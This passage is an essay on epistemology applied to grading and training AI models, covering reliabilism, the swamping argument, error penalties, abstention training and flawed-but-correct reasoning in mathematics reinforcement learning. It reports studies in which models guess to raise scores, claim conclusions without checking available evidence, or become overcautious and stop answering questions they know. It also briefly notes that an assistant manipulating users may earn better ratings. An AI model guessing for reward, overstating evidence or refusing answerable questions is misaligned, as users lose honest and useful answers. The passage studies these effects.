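The same problem arises for an imaginary model that answers arithmetic word problems. It gets 98% of plain problems right, but only 40% of those that contain an irrelevant number. In one problem, a baker sells 36 rolls in the morning and 59 in the afternoon, and 7 of her customers pay by card. When asked how many rolls she sells, the model often subtracts the 7 and answers 88. It would score about 92% on a test where one problem in ten contains an irrelevant number, but only 69% on problems from the public if half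 of them contain one.

Suppose the model answers the baker question correctly. The process that produced the answer is right 92% of the time if we describe it as "arithmetic" on that test, but 40% of the time if we describe it as "arithmetic with irrelevant details". A grader who gives credit for reliability could pass or fail the answer, depending on which description she chooses.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution to the generality problem. It must use a general principle to determine how belief-forming processes are described, give defensible verdicts on particular beliefs, and stay true to the reliabilist idea. The last requirement rules out sorting all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", because that would be evidentialism under another name.

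Conee and Feldman argue that everyday categories of belief-forming process are too broad. A brief glance can justify someone in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not in believing that it has a certain number of leaves. Classifying by habit doesn't work either, since someone may use several habits at once to identify a tree. Scientific categories also overlap, because one event can be an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. Conee and Feldman also deny that context can settle which description matters, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

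A tester has an easier task, because she can choose a description that suits the model's intended use. Conee and Feldman quote William Alston's definition, which works well here: a process is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations people typically encounter. A tester can find out what questions users ask, measure the success rate on each important kind, and say what each figure covers. For the arithmetic model, she should report the 40% as well as the 92%.

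### What a reliable machine adds to a good cup

A correct answer may be no better for having come from a reliable process. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski (2003) argues that a true belief gains nothing from having a reliable source, just as a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. A reliable espresso machine is valuable because espresso is, but a tap that drips reliably is not valuable, because nobody wants the drips.

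Philosophers call this the swamping argument, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Goldman and Olsson (2009) lay it out in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*. Suppose knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. If a belief is true, the reliability of the process does not raise its value, so knowledge is worth no more than a true belief from an unreliable process. Most philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept, and many have therefore rejected the reliabilist account of knowledge.

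The argument also supports outcome-only grading, because an answer confirmed by a trusted key would be just as true if the model had guessed it.

Evidentialists face the same difficulty if they value evidence only because it leads to truth. Zagzebski makes this objection to BonJour, who valued justification as a means to truth. Her solution is to compare believing to acting, instead of thinking of a belief as a product. An act can be better because of its motive, and on her view a love of truth can make a true belief more valuable. Goldman and Olsson object that this is too demanding, since a dog can know where it buried a bone without loving truth.

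Goldman and Olsson answer the swamping argument by arguing that a reliable process makes future success more likely. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso and is still on the counter, tomorrow's will probably be good too. They also imagine a driver on the way to Larissa, a city in Greece, who has to choose the right road at two forks. Her navigation system gives the correct direction at the first fork. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second as well, an advantage she doesn't have if it was right only by chance.

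Suppose one process is right 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and both give the right answer today. Today's answers are equally true, but the first process is more likely to be right again tomorrow. If results are independent, the chance of ten more right answers in a row is about 35% with the first process and 0.1% with the second.

The reply needs four conditions, which Goldman and Olsson think usually hold:

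- The same kind of problem is likely to come up again.
- The same method is likely to be available when it does.
- A person who has used the method without trouble is likely to use it again.
- A method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones.

If a developer replaces a model tomorrow with one that works differently, the reliability of today's model is weak evidence about tomorrow's answers. The last condition also brings back the problem of description, because the arithmetic model's success on plain questions is a good guide to other plain questions but not to questions with irrelevant numbers.

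These conditions sometimes fail, and some critics think an account of knowledge should explain why knowledge is always better than a lucky true belief. Goldman and Olsson answer that everyday generalisations allow exceptions, as when we say that birds fly even though a bird with oil on its feathers does not.

Christoph Jäger objects that the reply fits poorly with reliabilism, which does not require people to have any view of their own methods. The third condition may explain his concern, since people who reuse a method after it has worked seem to be judging it. Olsson and Jönsson (2011) concede in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs* that some of his concerns are legitimate but deny that they make the solution less plausible.

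Another objection is that the extra value belongs to the machine. A good cup from a reliable machine may be a sign that more good cups are coming, but that does not make the cup itself any better. The objection is serious if the aim is to explain why knowledge is better than true belief, but it matters less to a developer deciding which model to keep.

Olsson prefers this reply, but Goldman suggests instead that people first value reliable processes because they lead to truth, and later come to value them for their own sake. People seem to treat good motives this way, since they value a kind intention even when it achieves nothing. Goldman and Olsson admit that this does not happen with everything useful. For example, headache relief is no better for having come from an aspirin. Their hypothesis might explain why a teacher wants to give marks for method even when she knows the answer is right,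 but showing that she should would take a further argument.

### Craig's good informants

In 1990, Edward Craig asked why people would need the concept of knowledge, rather than how to define it. His answer was that they need to pick out good informants. Kusch and McKenna (2018) explain and defend this answer in *The genealogical method in epistemology*.

Craig imagines a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching the village needs a good informant. A good informant is as likely to be right as the inquirer's needs require. She is also honest, able to convince the inquirer, available, and understandable. The inquirer must also be able to recognise her as a good informant, perhaps because she is at the top of a tree. Craig treats these as features of typical cases and allows that some may be missing.

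Norman is likely to be right, but nobody can tell that he is worth asking. People may be torn about him because he has one important feature of a good informant and lacks another. When the pump model gave its first warning, nobody could tell that it was worth consulting either, but that changed as the engineers recorded its results.

Users of AI systems also need signs of a good informant, and a clear explanation can seem to be one. It is a useful sign only if answers with clear explanations are right more often than answers without them. A tester can measure whether they are.

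Craig also tries to explain why knowledge requires more than being right often enough for one person's purposes. People recommend informants to others, who may have more demanding needs. Anyone recommending an informant to everyone must choose one who would satisfy even a very demanding inquirer. Such an inquirer would not accept an informant who was right by luck. In Craig's account, the concept of knowledge develops from these demands.

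Other philosophers think the concept of knowledge has different functions, such as signalling that an inquiry can stop. Mikkel Gerken points out that a historian can say Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun without recommending Galileo as an informant. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have several functions and that nobody has developed a rival account in as much detail as Craig's. Even if rival accounts are right about some uses of "know", Craig's fits the case of someone deciding whether to consult an AI system.

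### Grading an answer, certifying a system and training a model

A grader can partly apply evidentialism by reading a single answer. She can check whether the stated support is true and whether the answer fits it, but she usually can't tell whether the model based the answer on that support. To apply reliabilism, she needs to know how often the same process answers other questions correctly.

One right answer gives a grader little information about which process a model used. Suppose she thinks the model is equally likely to have used a process that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 50% of the time. A right answer raises the probability that it used the better process from 50% to about 64%. Five right answers in a row raise it to about 95%, and ten to more than 99%. These figures assume that every question is a separate test, so ten rewordings of one memorised question would not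 count as ten.

A grader who has a trusted answer key and only has to tell a user whether an answer is correct needs neither reliabilism nor evidentialism. Without a key, she can at least test whether the answer is stable. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, developed a certificate for cases where a model recommends one of two options and nobody can check which is right. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, then reorder or reword it without changing the decision. Next they make the situation more specific, and finally they extend it to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes when the question is repeated, reordered or reworded gets no warrant. If it stays the same, it gets a higher grade the further it holds through the later tests.

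On 100 questions covering 22 topics, recommendations with higher grades tended to be those on which people independently agreed. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and a model with a consistent bias toward one option could earn a high grade. The certificate is therefore more convincing as evidence that a recommendation is unstable than as evidence that it is correct.

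Someone who certifies a system for public use has more reason to adopt a reliabilist standard. She is recommending it to strangers, some of whom may have demanding needs, so she should test it on many kinds of questions, including those it is likely to get wrong. Evidentialism gives her a reason to publish the results as well, because users get no evidence from a good record they never see. Explanations are most useful where the system has little track record, as with the new pumps. An engineer who knew that the model relied on a vibration found only in the old pumps would have good reason to distrust its next warning.

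A trainer can change the process as well as measure it. Suppose a model sometimes answers word problems by working out what the question asks, and sometimes by combining every number in the question. When all the numbers are relevant, the two methods may give the same answers and earn the same reward. The trainer can reward one method more than the other only by using questions with irrelevant numbers. A reliabilist should therefore want varied training questions, even if the trainer checks only final answers.

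A reliabilist need not want to reward every right answer. If each right answer earns one point, a process that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 points per question, and one that is right half the time averages 0.5. The better process has the advantage overall, but training still reinforces the worse one for half its answers. Goldman would not call Nelson justified just because his muddled reasoning once led him to a truth, so Goldman's theory gives a trainer no reason to reward that reasoning.

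A trainer could reduce the rewards for luck by giving credit only when the model answers a whole group of varied questions correctly. With groups of five independent questions, the better process would earn the reward about 59% of the time and the worse one about 3% of the time. Its advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to about 19:1. But a weak model would hardly ever earn a reward, so a trainer might begin by rewarding single answers and move to groups later.

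## Correct claims made without checking

A model that could look something up may answer without doing so and still be right. Its answer then has no support, although support was available. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) designed an experiment that separates this failure from being wrong.

### A table with one missing entry

In one of Bronder's tasks, the model gets a small table of five candidates and has to determine whether exactly one qualifies. A candidate qualifies only if every required entry is YES, and one entry is missing. The instructions define a missing entry as unknown, not false, allow the model one lookup, and specify where to look. The model can either name a candidate as established or answer "not established".

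In one case Lucas had three YES entries, while Emma had two and her third was missing. If the missing entry is NO, only Lucas qualifies. If it is YES, both do, and the right answer is "not established". The reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B included the fact that a YES would mean both qualified. The model then left Emma out because it could not confirm her entry, and named Lucas without looking the entry up.

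Other models also tend to treat a missing record as a "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models with plain instructions. All three drew negative conclusions from incomplete records more often than they wrongly failed to draw them from complete ones.

Each of Bronder's tables has two hidden versions, which differ only in the missing entry. A model can't tell them apart until it looks up that entry, so if it names Lucas without doing so, it is right in only one version. Outcome-only grading would give the same behaviour full marks in that version and none in the other.

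### Detecting the claim without an answer key

Bronder's detection rule uses only the visible table and the model's answer:

1. Check that the model has named a candidate as established.
2. Fill the missing entry with each value it could legally have.
3. Work out the correct answer for each value.
4. Flag the claim if those answers differ.

The correct answer is "Lucas" if Emma's missing entry is NO and "not established" if it is YES, so the rule flags the claim. If Emma had a NO elsewhere in her row, she could not qualify whatever the missing entry was. The visible table would then support "Lucas", and the model would not need the lookup.

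Vardi and Sedoc's certificate also works without an answer key, but it tests whether the model's recommendation changes when the question changes. Bronder's rule tests whether the correct answer would change, so it can flag a claim that the model repeats every time.

The rule needs a program that specifies how to solve the task, where the gap is, and what could fill it. Few everyday questions come with all that information. An outdated museum website, for example, doesn't indicate that the new opening hours are missing. The rule also doesn't catch excessive caution, since a model that always answered "not established" would never trigger it.

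Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice. Qwen3-32B made the lookup in 469 of the 512 first responses and an unsupported claim in 33, or about 6%. These claims came from 31 prompts, and for 29 of them the model made the claim in only one of the two runs. Google's Gemma 4 made the lookup all 512 times. That could reflect good judgement or just a habit of looking things up. Bronder did not give Gemma complete tables, which would have distinguished the two.

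### Forcing the lookup

On a separate set of 64 tables, Qwen3-32B made 21 unsupported claims, of which 11 were right by luck and 10 were wrong. Whenever the rule flagged a claim, a program did the lookup and gave the model the result. The model then corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

A check that intervened only on wrong answers would have produced the same 64 correct answers, but it would have needed an answer key and left 11 of the 64 without support.

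To test whether the model had changed its answers just because it had a second turn, Bronder returned to the 33 unsupported claims from the larger experiment and continued each one with three different lookup results. The model withdrew the claim every time the lookup showed that it was not established, and kept it every time the lookup supported it. When the lookup returned no value, the model never changed its answer, so the extra turn alone had no effect.

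Bronder is an independent researcher working alone. The experiments cover two models, each in one fixed setup, on artificial tables. Qwen3-32B made unsupported claims on about a third of the 64 tables but only about 6% of the time in later experiments, so neither figure is a good guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use. The model correctly answered all 32 additional tables that already had enough evidence, but the program deliberately forced a lookup on 30 of them, so these results can't be used to estimate how often the rule would require unnecessary checks.

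### Why right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing

Checking would still score higher than guessing under outcome-only grading on Bronder's 64 tables. The unsupported claims were right 11 times out of 21, while the model was right every time it made the lookup itself. But the advantage could disappear if guesses were usually right and lookups were penalised. For example, if the missing entry were NO 95% of the time and each lookup lost a tenth of a point, guessing NO would earn 0.95 points on average and checking would earn 0.9.

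Often a model has nothing to look up and can only answer or abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that grading then encourages models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a very unlikely guess raises the expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

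Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. The five models they tested still chose one of the remaining wrong options between 55% and 81% of the time. On an ordinary test, some such guesses would be right and earn full marks.

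The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a 0.6 chance of being right would earn 0.6 on average under right-or-wrong scoring. With the penalty, it would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At a 0.8 chance it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

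Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this method lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wanted high accuracy would have rejected it. When errors were penalized by 1 point, the method raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

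They then stated the scoring rule in each question. When errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and the method now helped at every penalty they tried. But without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

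### What a penalty leaves undone

An error penalty discourages low-confidence guesses, but it doesn't reduce the reward for a guess that turns out to be right. If the model with a 0.6 chance of being right answers anyway and is lucky, it earns the same full point as a model that checked. The penalty works only on average, because over many such questions the points lost on wrong guesses would outweigh those gained on lucky ones.

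The penalty does make checking more attractive. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a lookup that settles the question is worthwhile if it deducts fewer points than 1 − p, the chance that a guess would be wrong. With a 3-point penalty, a wrong guess scores 4 points less than a right answer, so the threshold rises to 4 × (1 − p). If the missing entry is NO 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.2 points, and the model should make a lookup that deducts 0.1. If it is NO 98% of the time, the threshold is only 0.08, and guessing scores better again.

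A model with the 98% figure would have good evidence that Lucas was probably the only qualifier. An evidentialist could accept "probably Lucas" but object to "established". The penalty is the same for both claims because it depends only on whether the named candidate is correct.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes a related point about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer without qualification, readers can't tell that they should expect 15 errors.

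### When penalties teach silence

Critics of error penalties object that models trained with them become too cautious. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that varied. Answering should score higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

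| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49 right, 51 wrong, 0 abstained | 61 right, 39 wrong, 0 abstained |
| −0.25 | 46 right, 46 wrong, 7 abstained | 60 right, 33 wrong, 7 abstained |
| 0 | 15 right, 6 wrong, 78 abstained | 56 right, 27 wrong, 16 abstained |
| 0.3 | 0 right, 0 wrong, 100 abstained | 48 right, 10 wrong, 41 abstained |

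With a reward of 0.3, a model should still answer when it has more than a 65% chance of being right, but Granite stopped answering altogether. Qwen made far fewer errors but also gave somewhat fewer right answers. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that a penalty can stop a model from answering questions it knows the answers to. The researchers trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering on a separate set of 500 questions that it was good at fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When the researchers made it answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

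Che and colleagues attribute this to how training on one question affects the others. Penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Once it almost never answers, there are hardly any right answers to reward. Training usually also pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull weakens at the same time. When Che and colleagues removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model stopped answering in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

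Some training methods also distort the penalty by dividing each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When the model nearly always abstains, a group usually contains at most one answer, and the division gives a wrong answer the same weight whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. Training then encourages answering whenever the model is more likely right than wrong, so it would encourage the guess with a 0.6 chance of being right, which the 3-point penalty was meant to prevent.

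Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c. The model receives a reward for each right answer, plus a separate reward for the confidence report, which is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. If the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, reporting 0.6 earns an average of 0.76 for the report, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.67. Whoever deploys the model can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence. The share of questions the small model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The method still gives the full reward for right answers to lucky ones, and relies on the confidence report to identify doubtful answers.

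Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then always scores above the group average, so training reinforces it before the model has learned to answer well. To avoid this, they reward abstention only when no response in the group is right, and otherwise penalise it as heavily as an error.

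This method can count a lucky guess as knowledge. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random eight times has about a 90% chance of being right at least once. The method would then reward the lucky guess and penalize any response in which the model said it didn't know. The risk is lower for questions without listed options, because random guesses are rarely right.

Gao and colleagues compared their method with other rewards on questions that people had typed into Google. With right-or-wrong rewards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 56% of the questions correctly and 44% incorrectly. With fixed rewards of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors, it answered 35% correctly and 12% incorrectly. With their method, it answered 43% correctly and 17% incorrectly.

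Which of these models is too cautious depends on the penalty for errors. If there is no penalty, the model that always answers scores highest. If each error cancels one right answer, Gao and colleagues' model scores highest. If each error loses 3 points, the most cautious model roughly breaks even, while theirs loses about 7 points per 100 questions and the one that always answers loses about 75.

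Other methods also try to limit caution. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right, and lowers it when the model refuses too often. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that their method fully preserved the original model's accuracy, though it beat fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 question sets.

### Requiring evidence before a conclusion

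A developer can also require evidence instead of relying on the model's confidence. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested a program that lets a model close a business task only when the model can show the required evidence. In one test, a model without the program accepted its own claim to have finished a task that lacked the evidence, while the program kept the task open. But a similar rule about complete files failed on material that Salas had not designed it for, where it stopped every file, complete or not.

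In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained models to investigate accidents and equipment failures. The model requests evidence over several turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and identifies what is missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no special training for this task, found the right cause in 84% of cases. But in 91% of its answers it stated as fact something that was only suggested, and it closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

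Bi and colleagues first trained a smaller model on example investigations, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. The model left open 94% of the undetermined cases, but it was too cautious and closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. The researchers then rewarded it solely for deciding correctly whether to close a case. This outcome-only grading corrected much of the excessive caution, and the model closed 81% of the cases it should have closed while leaving open 85% of the undetermined ones.

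Averaging those two rates gives the model a score of about 83%. A rule based only on which agency each case came from, with no use of the evidence, scored the same, because some agencies usually find a cause and others usually don't. To test whether the model relied on the evidence, Bi and colleagues removed the items that supported a conclusion from one copy of the file and the same number of other items from another copy. After the first stage of training, the share of cases the model closed was 26 percentage points lower when the supporting items were removed than when other items were. Later training that rewarded only outcomes weakened this dependence on evidence.

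Rewarding the quality of the conclusions, as judged by another model, worked worse, and the trained model learned never to close a case. Bi and colleagues used the altered files only for testing, but a trainer could also base rewards on them. The model would earn credit for closing a case only if it also left the case open when the supporting evidence was missing. A program could check both decisions without reading the model's reasons.

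## Mathematics problems marked by the final answer

Mathematics suits outcome-only grading because a program can compare a model's answer with the known one. People can also judge the steps of a solution, so researchers can measure how often a right answer comes from bad reasoning, and whether rewarding only the answer changes how often this happens. Their results partly conflict.

### Two ways to teach school mathematics

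*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions.

The researchers trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. The first learned from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The second learned to imitate every step of the human solutions. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common answer.

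The version trained on final answers got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, and the one trained on human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Human raters read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first set and 11.4% of the second. The raters often disagreed, so these figures depend on how many of them had to object to a solution. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

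One flawed positive came from a question about how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then multiplied by 2 to get the right answer, 12. Multiplying by 2 was correct, but the reason the model gave was that "there are 2 days in a day", which is nonsense.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. The outcome-trained model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The step-trained model learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. Both could also supply rewards for further training. The table gives the main results as percentages.

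| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Scores from the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
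| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Human solutions, then step rewards | Step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Uesato and colleagues compare 12.4% at best for training directly on final answers with 3.8% for step rewards. But the 12.4% applies only to models that had not first learned from human solutions. A model that first learned from human solutions and was then trained on final answers reached 3.7%. Learning from human solutions first seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of reward used afterwards.

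The outcome-trained reward model learned only from labels recording whether the final answer was right. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with those training labels (77%). Some of this difference is to be expected, because a good first step is labelled "wrong" if the solution later fails, and nobody could predict that from the first step. But the researchers found much the same result when they looked only at final steps. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

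This explains why the table shows a drop from 12.4% to 5.5% in the share of right answers with a wrong step when the researchers replaced the direct check of final answers with this reward model's scores. The reward model had also learned only from final answers. The researchers warn that this approach may not work in other subjects. Wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, whereas an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings from them.

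*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels when reward models had to choose the best of 500 solutions. It compared three kinds of label: marks for each step from a large step grader, a single mark for the whole solution from the same grader, and a check of the final answer. Step marks worked best at every amount of training data. The grader's single mark worked noticeably better than the final-answer check, probably because the check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The paper cautions that its problem set, MATH, may exaggerate this weakness of the final-answer check.

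### Flawed positives during reinforcement learning

Uesato and colleagues measured flawed positives after training, while *FAPO* tracked them during training. Three models first solved mathematics problems from a large training set. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then read the solutions with right answers and judged that 20% to 40% contained an invalid step, depending on which model had written them.

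The researchers then sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely got right, which suggested they would fade as it improved. But when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers, its accuracy rose while flawed positives stayed at about 30% of its right answers.

A preliminary trial gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model ended up better at competition problems than one trained with ordinary outcome rewards, but it improved more slowly at first. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times, producing two flawed positives and six wrong answers. If all eight get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rewarding the two flawed positives would at least move it towards the right answer.

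The method they settled on gives a sound solution a reward of +1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. As usual, the program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of spread.

In a group of eight with 2 sound solutions, 2 flawed positives and 4 wrong answers, the average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. The average of the squared rewards is 6/8 = 0.75, so the standard deviation is √(0.75 − 0.25²), or about 0.83. A flawed positive therefore gets (0 + 0.25)/0.83, or about +0.30, and becomes more likely.

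Later in training, the group might have 4 sound solutions, 2 flawed positives and 2 wrong answers. The average is now +0.25 and the standard deviation is unchanged, so a flawed positive gets about −0.30 and becomes less likely. Outcome-only rewards give +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one, so flawed and sound solutions get the same reward in both groups.

| Group and reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
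|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong, with the three-level reward | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Same group, outcome-only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong, with the three-level reward | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Same group, outcome-only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In a group of eight with s sound solutions and w wrong answers, the average reward is (s − w)/8. A flawed positive earns 0, so it is above the average and encouraged when w is larger than s, and below the average and discouraged when s is larger. The number of flawed positives doesn't affect which of these happens. Nobody has to decide when to stop encouraging them, because the change happens separately for each problem as the model learns to solve it.

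The switch can also come earlier or later than that point. With the three-level reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.8, against 32.1 with ordinary outcome rewards. The score rose to 39.6 when the researchers moved the switch earlier, to the point where sound solutions exceed half the number of wrong answers, which by their formula means giving a flawed positive a reward of −1/3 instead of 0. With a later switch, the score was 34.6. So it seems best to encourage flawed positives somewhat, but less than the default method does.

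The evidence that the model's reasoning improved is weaker than the evidence about its answers. Qwen3-32B labelled the examples used to train the flaw detector and also judged the finished models, so some of the improvement could be limited to the kinds of flaws it tends to detect. The researchers also hand-checked 20 right answers from each model on each of three tests. They found flaws in 15 of 60 answers from the model trained with ordinary rewards and 9 of 60 from the model trained with theirs, a difference that chance could produce. Most of those flaws came from a multiple-choice science test, where guessing is easier.

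### Why answer-only rewards may favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding only the final answer can still encourage sound reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns more reward on average.

The proof covers a simplified version of the training method. Let p be the chance that a solution is sound, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. On average, sound solutions earn (1 − p)(α − β) more than this, and unsound ones earn p(α − β) less. Training therefore makes sound solutions more common as long as α is greater than β. The proof also assumes that each group of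 attempts is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts, of which 50 are sound and 150 are unsound, and 45 in each group reach the right answer. The average reward is 90/200 = 0.45. Sound attempts average 0.9 and unsound ones 0.3, so training favours the sound ones, as Wen and colleagues say. But half of the right answers are flawed positives, and training reinforces every one of them. The theorem covers unsound attempts in general, including the many that fail, so it doesn't address the worry about flawed positives, which are the unsound attempts that succeed.

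The theorem is even consistent with a constant share of flawed positives. Suppose sound solutions always reach the right answer. Early in training, a model gets 40 answers right out of 100, with 28 sound solutions and 12 flawed positives. Later it gets 80 right, with 56 sound solutions and 24 flawed positives. The number of sound solutions has doubled, but flawed positives are still 30% of the right answers. This can happen if the model also gets better at reaching right answers by unsound means, as it does here, where 12 of 72 unsound attempts succeed at first and 24 of 44 later.

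Putting all unsound reasoning into one category also hides differences within it. If a rule of thumb gets 95% of the training problems right and careful reasoning gets 90%, training will favour the rule of thumb. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail this way, because a model may start out with biases that happen to produce right answers.

Wen and colleagues ran their experiments in response to a finding by Yue and colleagues, who gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, models without this kind of training solved at least as many problems as models with it. This suggested that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that the models without the training got some of their answers right by luck.

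The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be sound. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning.) Both measures use a larger sample of G attempts. If D of them have a right answer and sound reasoning, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K attempts from the other G − D) / (ways to choose K attempts from all G).

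Pass@K uses the number of right answers in place of D. In the earlier group of 2 sound solutions, 2 flawed positives and 4 wrong answers, there are 28 possible pairs of attempts. Six pairs contain no right answer, so Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%. Fifteen contain no sound solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on one with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning in each solution several times, and they checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

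They also repeated the training for two weeks and tracked the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which rose slowly from the start. After 180 steps, nearly all the model's attempts at many of the easier training problems reached the right answer, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

### How much a learner can infer from a total mark

Even if outcome rewards encourage sound reasoning, they could be inefficient, since one mark for a long solution does not show which step went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions this inefficiency is smaller than people have assumed.

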